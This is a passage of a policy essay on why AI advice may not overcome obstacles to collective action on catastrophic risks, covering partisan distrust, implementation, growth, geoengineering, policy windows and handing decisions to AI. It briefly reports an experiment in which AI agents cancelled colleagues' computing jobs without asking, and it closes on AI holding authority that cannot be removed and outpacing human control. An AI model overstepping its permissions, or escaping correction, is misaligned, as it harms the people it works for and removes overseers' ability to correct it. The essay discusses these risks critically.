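A faction that is losing the argument can attack the AI adviser's credibility. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians.

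People who got no warning moved 1.20 points towards the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who got the strong warning moved 0.86 points, or 28% less, and a milder warning cut the effect by 23%. The share of people who gave up the belief completely fell from 34% to 22%. People who were warned kept listening, but they wrote more and argued back harder.

ChatGPT kept most of its influence, so an accusation of bias is only a partial defense. But making the accusation takes a few sentences, which is much easier than answering an AI's arguments. The experiment found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in how well it worked. The strong warning also made people less supportive of politicians using AI to research policy. In real politics, people might hear such accusations for years from leaders they trust. Some of the accusations will also be fair. University of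 Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that popular chatbots tended to favor certain Danish parties when asked for voting advice.

AI conversations can also reduce hostility between factions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans discussed an issue with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. People normally felt much warmer towards their own party than towards the other. A chatbot from the other party that agreed with them reduced this gap by 11%, compared with one from their own party that agreed. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed reduced it by 7%, mainly because people felt less warm towards their own party.

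The conversations worked mostly when they contradicted what people expected of the parties. They didn't change people's views on the issue, and nearly all the effects had disappeared a month later. Such conversations might help two delegations get through a tense week of talks, but they would still disagree about the treaty.

### One adviser for both sides

Factions could avoid some of these problems by sharing an adviser, or at least a method for settling facts. Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* sets three conditions: people must trust their AI advisers, the advisers' methods must be reliable enough to deserve that trust, and different advisers must share enough of those methods for each side to accept the other's reasoning. Everyone would then know the facts and know that everyone else knew them, which would make it safer to act together.

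Goldhaber's argument is about the danger of AI that rapidly improves itself, but it also applies to other risks. It is strongest where the parties only need to coordinate, as in the experiments where groups cooperated once everyone knew the threshold for disaster. It is weaker against free riding, which persists in Barrett's model even though every country knows the facts.

Negotiators have used a shared adviser before. In the 1970s, governments drafting the UN treaty on the law of the sea disagreed about what companies should pay to mine the deep seabed. India, speaking for developing countries, wanted $60 million per site in advance, and the United States wanted no advance fee. Roger Fisher and William Ury describe in *Getting to Yes* how a computer model from MIT broke the deadlock by leading both sides to change their positions. The Indian delegate learned from it that a fee that large,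 due years before a mine earned anything, would make mining almost impossible. The Americans, who had got most of their figures from mining companies, learned that the companies could afford to pay something.

The model came from an American university, but delegates gradually accepted it as objective, perhaps because neither side liked its results. Even so, the United States voted against the finished treaty in 1982 because President Reagan objected to other parts of the mining rules, and the country still hasn't ratified it.

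The factions could come to trust an AI in a similar way. They could choose its questions and sources together and have their own AIs check its reports for errors. Each could also ask it a question openly, ask again while posing as the other side, and compare the answers. Egorov and Sonin describe a more formal version of this test, which varies a user's stated preferences and beliefs separately. The test can show how much the answers depend on the facts, even when nobody knows the right answer. A public record of the AI's forecasts would also help, though it would take years to build.

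Goldhaber admits that all this might fail. People may be unable to tell whether the advice is wise, the companies that build the advisers have interests of their own, and many groups will claim that their AI is the truthful one. A party that benefits from delay may also refuse to take part. India and the United States both wanted an agreement on fees, but a company that keeps its market while regulators are unsure has a reason to prolong their uncertainty.

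A shared adviser would also need to know what its users want. In one experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With one model, separate agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent acting for everyone achieved 64%. In the largest groups, as few as 10% of the separate agents did anything. Agents running on some other models cancelled their colleagues' jobs without asking.

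In groups of four and eight, separate agents beat the single agent once they had a leader that had no jobs of its own and was told to rank the jobs by value. They had lacked someone to set priorities, and the leader could do this because each job had a definite value. Factions fighting over a law have no agreed scale of value, and much of their dispute is about what that scale should be.

Some opponents of the gas-heater rules near Los Angeles thought the rules would force people to give up gas, although customers could still have bought gas heaters. Many others worried about the cost of upgrading their homes. An adviser that both sides trusted could have corrected the first belief and estimated the cost for each household. In the raffle, this would change the stakes instead of multiplying everyone's efforts. If $40 million of the opponents' $100 million came from mistaken fears, correcting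 them would raise the supporters' chance from 17% (20/120) to 25% (20/80).

The gas company would still lose sales, and some households would still pay more so that other people could breathe cleaner air. The regulator estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. An AI could improve that estimate, but the two sides would still have to decide how much those households should pay to prevent the deaths.

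## Failure to carry out policies after adoption

After a safety law passes, officials still have to hire staff, write detailed rules, inspect firms and get people to comply. Political scientists call this stage implementation. *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), an early article on the subject, says it begins once a legislature has passed a law and committed money to it. AI may be especially useful at this stage because overworked officials usually want help, whereas an oil company doesn't want to be persuaded to support a carbon price.

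### Seventy agreements in Oakland

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, promised about $23 million for public works in Oakland, California. It expected the projects, mainly an aircraft hangar and a marine terminal, to create about 3,000 jobs, mostly for unemployed Black residents. The money was available, and the city, the port and local employers all supported the plan. Three years later the agency had spent only about $3 million, and the projects had created very few of the jobs.

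In *Implementation* (1984, first published in 1973), Pressman and Wildavsky found that everyone agreed on the programme's goal and no powerful opponent was to blame for its problems, but each party had other priorities. The port asked for more money when the cost of the hangar rose, and the Navy delayed the terminal because of its effect on flights at a nearby air station. The programme required 30 decisions, which needed 70 separate agreements. If each agreement had an independent 95% chance of being reached, the chance of reaching all 70 would be under 3% (0.95⁷⁰). At 99% each, it would be about 49%.

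These figures are usually quoted as a reason for pessimism, but they also show how much small improvements can help. If an AI raised each chance from 95% to 99%, perhaps by drafting clearer requests and spotting objections early, success would be about 18 times as likely.

Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, objected that the percentages have no empirical basis and that the model fits only one special kind of programme. The agreements also aren't independent, and officials adapt when they meet resistance. If an official can go back once to each party that refuses, again with a 95% chance of agreement, the chance of getting all 70 agreements is about 84%. Officials can also settle several matters at one meeting, or reduce the programme so that it needs fewer agreements. Once most parties have signed, the rest may not want to be the ones who stop the programme.

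These tactics help explain why so many programmes succeed despite the arithmetic. But asking again takes time, and a delay of a few weeks matters far more in a pandemic than it did in Oakland.

### What a government needs to carry out a decision

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, and responding to a cholera outbreak requires every part of it. The health ministry needs money for clean water and treatment, staff who can reach the villages, and information about where people are falling ill. It needs authority over local officials, who might prefer to hide cases. It also needs public compliance, because people have to boil their water and bring in the sick.

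| Part of state capacity | What AI could add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Less waste and better detection of tax fraud | A budget that a parliament or donor has cut |
| Staff | Training, paperwork and advice for junior staff | Nurses and inspectors on the spot |
| Information | Faster reports, forecasts and translation | Samples from places without a laboratory |
| Authority | Evidence that someone has ignored an order | The power to make that person obey |
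| Public compliance | Clear answers in every local language | Trust, if the government has lost it |

A shortage in one part of implementation can waste a strength in another. If AI detects an outbreak a week sooner but the health ministry has no vehicles to reach it, the earlier warning saves nobody. Implementation also depends on public compliance, which is easy to overlook because it lies outside the government. *Democratic Policy Implementation in an Ambiguous World* (2023) argues that a written policy solves nothing until people change their behavior.

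### Missed deadlines for outbreak control

The International Health Regulations require governments to be able to detect, report and respond to outbreaks. The version that took effect in 2007 gave them until June 2012 to build the "core capacities" for this, which include laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff. Only about a fifth said they had met the deadline, and 118 countries asked for two more years. By late 2014, 64 countries, about a third, reported that they had the capacities. Many of the others had their deadline extended again, to 2016.

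Governments also scored themselves, so the true record may have been worse. Their average score has stayed at around 65 out of 100 in recent years.

Guinea was among the countries that were not ready. Ebola spread there for about three months before a laboratory identified it in March 2014. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

That July, an infected traveller carried the virus to Lagos, one of Africa's largest cities. Nigeria stopped the outbreak after 20 cases because it already had an emergency centre and trained staff from its campaign against polio. The staff traced nearly 900 people who might have caught the virus and made about 18,500 visits to check them for symptoms. An AI could have organised the list and planned the routes, but people would still have had to make the visits.

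### Did preparedness scores predict Covid-19 deaths?

In October 2019, NTI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. It gave each of 195 countries a score out of 100 for their ability to prevent and handle outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5, and Britain came second. Within a year, both had reported some of the world's highest death rates from Covid-19. Several early studies found that the index did not predict how countries fared, and some found that countries with higher scores did worse.

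Reported deaths are a poor basis for this comparison. Rich countries tend to score well, but they also have more old people, who were more likely to die of the disease, and they record deaths more completely. Suppose one country loses 1,000 people per million and records every death, while another loses 1,500 per million and records a fifth of the deaths. The first country did better, but its reported death rate is more than three times the second's.

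In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, corrected for this by using excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) and adjusting for age. Countries with higher scores then tended to have lower death rates, although the United States still did much worse than expected from its score.

Thomas Bollyky and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in 2022. They compared infections and deaths in 177 countries, also allowing for age, and found that preparedness scores explained little of the difference. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. They estimated that the world would have had about 13% fewer infections if every country had at least matched Denmark's trust in government, and about 40% fewer if every country had at least matched its trust between people.

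Those estimates assume that trust causes the difference. Causation may partly run the other way, because people have good reason to trust a government that handles emergencies well. The two studies also measured different outcomes, so preparation could have reduced deaths without doing much to prevent infections.

The index relied on public documents, so a country could earn points for a plan that its leaders later ignored. AI could write excellent plans for every government and raise their scores without making anyone follow the plans. It could also advise a health ministry on how to earn trust, for example by admitting uncertainty and correcting mistakes quickly. But the ministry would have to behave that way for years, even when the truth embarrassed the minister.

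### Bioweapons laws and climate pledges

Joining a treaty doesn't put its rules into national law. The Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from making such weapons. The United States ratified it in 1975 but made it a crime for private citizens to develop these weapons only in 1990. Many members still lack a complete set of laws to carry out the treaty, and in recent years only a little over half have filed the annual report that members agreed to exchange.

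The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and relies on a support unit in Geneva, where about four staff help nearly 190 member states. The organisation that oversees the treaty on chemical weapons has around 500 staff.

AI could help those four people do much more by comparing each country's laws, in their original language, with the convention, finding the gaps and drafting the missing clauses. But governments have had model laws to copy for years. A small country without a biotechnology industry may have more urgent business in parliament. Once it passes a law, it also has to find someone who can inspect a laboratory.

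The UN Environment Programme estimates the gap between governments' climate pledges and their policies every year. Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and carrying out the latest pledges in full would reduce this to 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Poor implementation therefore accounts for 0.2°C. The Paris Agreement aims for well below 2°C, so on these figures the weakness of the pledges contributes more to the excess warming than the failure to carry them out.

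Emissions cuts show the same pattern. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary, reports that the pledges would cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. Returning to 1.5°C by 2100 with as little overshoot as possible would require a 45% cut.

The implementation gap also looks small because some pledges require little. The climate scientist Rogelj (2026) notes that many countries need stronger policies to meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035. Countries that are on track have typically set targets much weaker than current trends would achieve, so they are unlikely to miss them.

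The gap is wider when longer-term promises are included. Renewable Matter's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026) gives 2.1°C of warming for UNEP's most ambitious scenario, which in past years has assumed that governments also keep their net zero promises. That is 0.7°C less than under current policies.

A government can also withdraw a pledge before carrying it out. *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), a summary from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, puts the previous year's estimate of warming under full implementation at 2.3–2.5°C. Renewable Matter reports that UNEP attributes the worse outlook to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions.

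An AI could track every country's policies against its pledge and point out the cheapest way to catch up. This would be most useful to governments that are behind because they lack analysts, and less useful to a government that chose an easy target on purpose.

### HIV treatment after the 2025 cuts

Effective drug combinations for HIV have existed since 1996, and a year's supply now costs well under $100 in poor countries. The United States had been providing 73% of donor money for HIV when it stopped almost all its foreign health aid in January 2025.

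Stover, Sonneveldt and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance on HIV, tuberculosis, family planning*, projected that 4.1 million more people would die of AIDS in 55 countries between 2025 and 2030, with a range from 1.6 to 6.6 million, if all American funding ended and nobody replaced it. The figure of about four million is commonly given, without that condition, as the number of deaths these cuts will cause. In Zambia, they assumed that the share of people with HIV who get treatment would fall from 94% to 44%. They also found that restoring the money for treatment alone would avoid most of the additional deaths, though there would still be nearly a million more infections.

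The worst case has not happened. The American government soon allowed much of the treatment it had been funding to resume. *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026), the annual report of UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, says that international HIV aid fell by 18% in 2025. It also says that 32.1 million people are on treatment and that fewer people are dying of AIDS.

Prevention has suffered more visibly. The number of people taking HIV prevention drugs has fallen by 446,000, according to Euronews' *Aid cuts leave 446,000 fewer people on HIV prevention drugs, UN warns* (2026). South Africa's health ministry reported in 2025 that more than 8,000 health workers paid with American money had lost their jobs.

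Good analysis can limit this kind of damage. *The cost of the plunge* estimated that ending American support in South Africa without replacing it would raise AIDS deaths by 33–38% between 2025 and 2028, and that replacing it would cost the government between $710 million and $1.5 billion. If the government could afford only part of that, it would save the most lives by protecting treatment first. An AI could do the same calculation for every district in Africa and so help save lives on a smaller budget, but South Africa's government would still have to find at least $710 million to replace all the services.

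A cheaper or simpler drug would let the same budget reach more people. Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection, needs only two doses a year. UNAIDS reports that it had reached 175,000 people in nine African countries by October 2026. From 2027, generic versions should cost $40 per person per year in eligible lower-income countries. AI could find more drugs like it, but someone would still have to give each injection, and a gay man who fears arrest may not come to the clinic for it.

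### What AI has done in public services so far

A health officer in a poor district may have no statistician, lawyer or senior doctor to consult. An AI on a phone can do some of the work of each, so the weakest administrations may have the most to gain. This is the best reason to think that AI could help governments carry out the policies they adopt, and some evidence already supports it.

India's National Centre for Disease Control uses an AI system called Health Sentinel to search the news for signs of outbreaks. Between April 2022 and mid-2025, it processed more than 300 million articles and identified over 95,000 health events. Experts at the centre selected about 3,500 of these as possible outbreaks. No team of officials could have read that many articles, but the figures don't show how many outbreaks ended sooner as a result.

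AI has also made some paperwork much faster. In 2025 a British government tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Another British tool converts old planning documents into usable data in about three minutes each, instead of an hour or two. Such tools could speed up permits for clean energy, but not by reducing delays caused by objections.

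The gains from general office assistants are less certain. In a trial of Microsoft's Copilot with 20,000 British civil servants in late 2024, users reported saving 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial at about the same time. Users there also reported saving time, but the evaluators found no good evidence that staff got more done.

Inspectors could prevent more harm by choosing better which sites to visit. The economists Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel studied the US workplace safety agency, which had picked some of its inspections at random. They calculated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many serious injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used machine learning to choose the workplaces. A regulator with only a few inspectors for biological laboratories might also benefit, although it would have far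 fewer past accidents to learn from.

Some of the best evidence on advice for front-line staff comes from private clinics. In Nairobi, OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health tested an AI assistant that warned clinicians about possible mistakes. Over nearly 40,000 patient visits in 2025, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. But the assistant ran on a model much weaker than those available at the end of 2026, so a repeat with a newer model might find larger gains.

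### Ignored warnings and missing staff

The Nairobi clinics also had to learn how to use the assistant. At first, clinicians left more than a third of its most serious warnings unresolved. That share fell to about a fifth after managers coached them and tracked how they responded. The ministries that need the most help have too few managers and would find this coaching and tracking hard to copy.

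Poor countries also lack the equipment. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries use the internet, and many rural clinics have unreliable electricity. Rich governments have a milder problem. In 2024 an estimated 28% of the British central government's computer systems were out of date, which makes it harder to connect new AI tools to them. AI can help rewrite old software, so this obstacle may shrink faster than the shortage of electricity.

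Even an accurate system may change nothing if officials don't act on its findings. Taha Barwahwala and colleagues trained a model to find fake companies in an Indian state's tax records. Inspections of the companies it flagged confirmed that it was accurate. Yet the inspections did not significantly increase the number of registrations the tax department cancelled or the amount of tax it recovered. The researchers attributed this partly to the difficulty of fitting the model into the department's procedures.

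Officials can also use their own judgement when carrying out a policy. In Virginia, judges received risk scores meant to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the judges often departed from the recommendations and that imprisonment did not fall overall. This discretion can help, because a judge or a nurse may know something that the system doesn't, but better recommendations can then have much less effect than their accuracy suggests.

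Information helps least when the people in charge would prefer not to use it. In 2006 a charity in Rajasthan, India, began using time-stamping machines to record whether government nurses were at work, and the local health administration agreed to dock the pay of those who weren't. Attendance rose sharply at first. Within 16 months, officials were excusing so many absences that nurses with the machines came to work no more often than nurses without them. A more intelligent machine would have recorded the same absences, and officials could still have excused them.

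Corrupt officials have a stronger reason to get around such a system. In September 2025 the Albanian government appointed an AI "minister", Diella, and promised it would make public contracts free of corruption. Three months later, a court put the head of the agency that built Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging contracts. AI can make fraud easier to spot, but this helps only if honest people control the system and prosecutors are free to act on what it finds.

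The new American policy on synthetic DNA will depend on people in the same way. AI could generate disguised sequences to test suppliers' software, and it could read their records for signs of carelessness. But NIST will need staff to run the tests, and if a famous university buys from an uncertified supplier, an official will have to decide whether to cut off the university's funding.

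## Ways round the obstacles that do not rely on advice

AI could do more than advise governments, and this might end a deadlock that advice alone could not. It could make a country rich enough to compensate everyone who loses from a safety measure, or make protection so cheap that one government can act without the others. People could also let AI make some decisions itself.

### Whether growth would pay off the losers

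Suppose compensating a country's coal regions would cost $10 billion. That is 1% of national income in a $1 trillion economy, but only 0.1% if AI makes the economy ten times larger. A later government would also have less reason to cancel a payment that was small relative to the economy, so the regions could trust the promise more. But the compensation needed might also rise, because miners would compare the offer with what everyone else now earned, and an oil field could become more valuable in an economy that used more energy.

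Richer people may also be willing to spend a larger share of their income on safety. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a planner who can reduce the dangers of new technology by giving up some consumption. Under its central assumption about how fast extra consumption loses its value, losing 1% of consumption matters only about a third as much to a person who is ten times richer (10^−0.5 ≈ 0.32). Survival is also worth more to someone with a better life to lose. The planner therefore spends nothing on safety at first and a growing share later, so the yearly risk of catastrophe rises and then falls. In the paper's illustration, the risk is about 0.1% a year today and starts falling in about 25 years.

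This planner decides for everyone and always chooses the best policy, so the model contains no groups organised against policies that would hurt them, no one who can veto a policy, and no rival states. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result. A critic in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early version of the work, objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are.

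Rich countries could already afford many of the measures they neglect. Ecuador wanted $3.6 billion to leave its oil in the ground, about 0.005% of one year's world output, and received almost none of it. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to Jones in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. That implies spending up to $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death, more than the country's yearly output per person. Growth would make safety easier to afford, but a shortage of money doesn't explain why governments spend so little on it now.

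### Absolute and relative gains

More wealth may not settle a dispute between people who care how much they have compared with each other. Suppose a deal would make one military rival richer by 30 and the other by 50. The first might refuse, because the second could spend the extra 20 on weapons. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations quoted by The Open University, argued that even large gains for both sides won't produce cooperation while each fears how the other will use its new strength. If the second rival paid the first 10, both would be 40 richer. But if each insists on getting ahead of the other, no payment can satisfy both.

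Political scientists disagree about how often this happens. Powell (1991) argued that states' concern with relative gains depends on the constraints they face. If war is too destructive to be a serious option, for example, a rival's gain is less threatening. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal found that the problem is most serious between two states and much weaker among many, partly because two states that make a deal can both get ahead of the rest. Joseph Grieco objected in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, an exchange with Powell and Snidal, that Snidal's assumptions avoided the problem. If Snidal is right, growth should help climate talks among nearly 200 countries more than nuclear talks among three.

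*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a more hopeful view of rivals, suggesting that if AI promises enormous wealth, leaders may care more about avoiding disaster than about enlarging their share of the wealth. This is plausible for leaders who want what money can buy, such as longer lives for their citizens, but less plausible for a leader who wants a particular piece of territory, because growth doesn't create more of it.

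The same distinction matters within a country. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) points out that if AI raises total output, some redistribution could leave every kind of worker better off. In the example below, two groups of workers of equal size start with a wage of 100. AI raises one group's wages and lowers the other's, and the government taxes the first group to compensate the second.

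| Stage | Wage of those AI helps | Wage of those it displaces | Tax to restore the old wage of 100 | Tax to make wages equal again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 400 | 80 | 5% | 40% |
| Later | 1,000 | 70 | 3% | 46.5% |

Economic growth makes it easier to compensate people for what they have lost but harder to keep them level with the winners, and the winners have to pay in either case. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that without redistribution, a narrow group such as the owners of AI companies and data centres would probably capture most of the gains. The losses from any tax to share those gains would then be concentrated on this group, which would have far more money to fight the tax than an oil company has today. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which AI concentrates the world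 economy so much that democratic institutions break down.

Some of this growth would come from AI's inventions, which count as advice. If the growth let governments buy out coal regions that they can't afford to buy out now, the pessimists would be wrong about those regions. But governments would have to tax the new wealth before they could use it as compensation, and that tax would also have losers and people who could veto it.

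### Protection that one country can buy

A government can stockpile protection without asking other countries. The United States needed no treaty to store enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. Governments could also stockpile reusable respirators, which can filter out airborne viruses that nobody has identified yet. At $30 each, respirators for ten million essential workers would cost $300 million, which a large foundation could pay even if the government refused.

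The pessimists' claim can fail here. If AI designs a respirator that is cheap and comfortable enough for one funder to buy in bulk, better knowledge will have produced protection without anyone giving up a veto. The funder still has to want to buy it and workers still have to wear it, but these are much smaller obstacles than getting a treaty agreed.

Other defences can frighten a country's rivals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a truly effective missile defence, which would let its owner launch a nuclear attack without fear of retaliation. A rival that expected this might strike before the defence was ready. A stockpile of respirators is safer for everyone partly because it gives its owner little power over anyone else.

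Solar geoengineering is also cheap enough for one country to do alone, but it would affect the whole world. The usual proposal is to spray tiny particles high into the atmosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 did this naturally, and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or so. In 2018 Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated that a gradually expanding programme would cost an average of a little over $2 billion a year for its first 15 years, which dozens of governments could afford.

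Cutting emissions suffers from free riders, but geoengineering could suffer from what Wagner and the economist Martin Weitzman called a free driver. Geoengineering costs so little that the country that wants the most cooling can set the temperature for everyone. Suppose three countries want to cool the planet by 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5 degrees, and each suffers harm equal to the square of the difference between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets. With no cooling, the total harm is 2.54 (0.04 + 0.25 + 2.25). If the third country acts alone and cools the planet by 1.5 degrees, the total rises to 2.69 (1.69 + 1 + 0). A compromise at the average, about 0.73 degrees, would reduce it to 0.93, but the third country has no need to compromise.

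The conflict might be milder in practice. Peter Irvine and colleagues found in a 2019 modelling study that offsetting about half of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide would make very few regions worse off. Countries might then agree on a moderate amount of cooling and disagree only about whether to go further. But they would have to maintain the cooling for decades. If they stopped suddenly while carbon dioxide was still high, the warming they had prevented would return within a few years.

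A small incident has already shown how others may react. In 2022 an American start-up launched balloons in Mexico carrying a tiny amount of sulphur dioxide, without asking the government, and in January 2023 Mexico announced that it would ban such experiments. AI could forecast each region's rainfall under different amounts of cooling, which would help if countries disagreed about the effects, but it couldn't make a cold country and a hot one want the same temperature. It would also make the engineering easier, so more governments would be able to act without consulting the rest.

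### Policy windows after a shock

Sometimes an event changes what is politically possible. The political scientist John Kingdon explained how in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews with people involved in health and transport policy. He described three largely separate processes: people notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood and the people in office change. A policy window opens when a crisis or an election lets advocates bring the three together. It usually closes soon, so a proposal that isn't ready may have to wait years for another chance.

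The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 opened such a window. The United States and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since 1958. In August 1962 the Americans and the British offered a choice of two treaties, one banning all tests and one allowing them only underground. The Soviet Union rejected both. In June 1963 the two superpowers agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in July they settled the terms of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks. It was close to the treaty allowing underground tests that the Soviet Union had rejected the year before. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

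Those drafts helped because a frightening event had made both leaders keener to reach an agreement. They still couldn't agree to ban underground tests as well, because the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three. The shock made a treaty possible for the tests that could be banned without either side letting inspectors in.

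Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, yet it didn't have a comparable effect on preparations for the next pandemic. Jones calculates that the United States in effect spent about 4% of its yearly output, or more than $800 billion, through lost economic activity to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests and early warning. The plan was detailed and the danger was fresh, but Congress never provided most of the money. Kingdon observed that attention can fade because people think they have dealt with a problem, or because they tire of its costs. Governments did agree on a pandemic treaty in 2025, but they haven't finished the annex it needs to take effect.

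A ready plan therefore isn't enough, but it can determine what happens while a window is open. AI advice may matter most in preparing these plans. An AI could keep a draft law, a budget and a list of likely supporters up to date for hundreds of possible emergencies, including ones that no human team has time to prepare for. If a disguised DNA order caused an outbreak, Congress could have a workable bill within a day instead of spending the first months writing one.

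Advice could also help leaders during the crisis itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations during the Cuban Missile Crisis and believed that the group would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours. An AI that could compare the options in minutes might have given them the benefit of a longer discussion. But the AI would do more harm than good if its speed encouraged both sides to decide faster.

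Opponents and opportunists will have plans ready too. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks, and it included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. There may also be more chances to change policy than anyone can use. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and previously advised the White House, expects AI to produce a series of overlapping emergencies, and governments to make much of their AI policy during them (Ball 2026, *The Silent Consensus*). He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that a democratic government is in a sense meant to be reactive, because it should respond to what the public wants.

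Waiting for a shock is a poor strategy when the first one could be the catastrophe. A near miss or a small outbreak can be a useful warning, but after a full nuclear war, few people would be left to apply what they had learned.

### Handing decisions to AI

People could avoid the difficulty of acting on AI advice by letting an AI decide. In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about whether to do this. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he had also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions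 even if they decide less well. Alexandr Wang of Meta opposed any "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that people should have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Newsweek*'s *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Amodei accused Axios of confusing an AI that governs people with one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

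Some critics think the denials leave the main question open. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that Amodei's reply matches his public record, but argues that no AI company has a workable alternative to a handover. The only better plan Mowshowitz knows of is not to build superintelligence. That would require rival companies and countries to hold back together, which is another collective action problem. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball thinks many people in the industry expect AI to take charge because it seems inevitable, not because they agree that it would be good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that an employee of a large AI company didn't want to be ruled by a benevolent AI, but saw no other outcome once superintelligence exists.

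For catastrophic risks, a formal handover faces the same obstacles as the policies it is meant to deliver. A legislature would have to give an AI the power to set a carbon price, and members who oppose a high price would vote against an AI they expected to set one. Russia won't accept binding rules on autonomous weapons, so it has no reason to accept an AI that could impose them. The public may object too. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, describes a handover as extremely unpopular outside the AI world.

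Delegation has a better chance if the parties agree to it before they know how each decision will affect them. Suppose an AI will settle ten issues, and each country expects to gain 5 on seven of them and lose 8 on the other three. Each would veto its three losses if it could vote on each issue separately, but it gains 11 overall (35 − 24) by accepting all ten decisions. Similarly, members of the ozone treaty agreed to accept majority votes on some future decisions. But good AI advisers would make such agreements harder to reach, because they could predict the decisions and tell each country which ones to exclude. A country could also leave after its first big loss, unless something held it to the agreement.

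*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI could supply that enforcement too. Countries might restrict their automated armies so that they could not break a treaty, or let a neutral "treaty bot" enforce it. This would address the commitment problem, since a later government couldn't go back on the promise. But it would also make mistakes harder to correct, and the paper warns that such an agreement could last indefinitely even if every party came to regret it.

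People can also hand over power without voting to. A minister might accept an AI's recommendation every time because rivals who do so get better results. The minister would keep the formal power to decide but hardly use it. This could remove obstacles caused by an official's caution or lack of time. It would help less when a country blocks a treaty because its interests conflict with everyone else's, since that country's AI would presumably serve the country's own interests.

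Supporters of delegating decisions to AI compare it with self-driving cars. Once evidence shows that a car drives more safely than a person, they say, refusing to let it drive leads to avoidable deaths. An AI in charge of pandemic defences might act in minutes, and it wouldn't need campaign donations or votes. If it prevented millions of deaths, many people might come to regard its authority as legitimate, much as they accept an independent central bank.

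But passengers agree that a car should get them to their destination without a crash, while voters disagree about how much a coal region should give up for people who live near the sea, and accident statistics can't settle that. Voters can also remove a government that chooses badly, but they might have no way to remove an AI. The AI might pursue goals nobody intended, or one error might affect every country at once. Amodei himself warns that if AI builds its own successors without enough human supervision, its abilities could grow faster than people can control.

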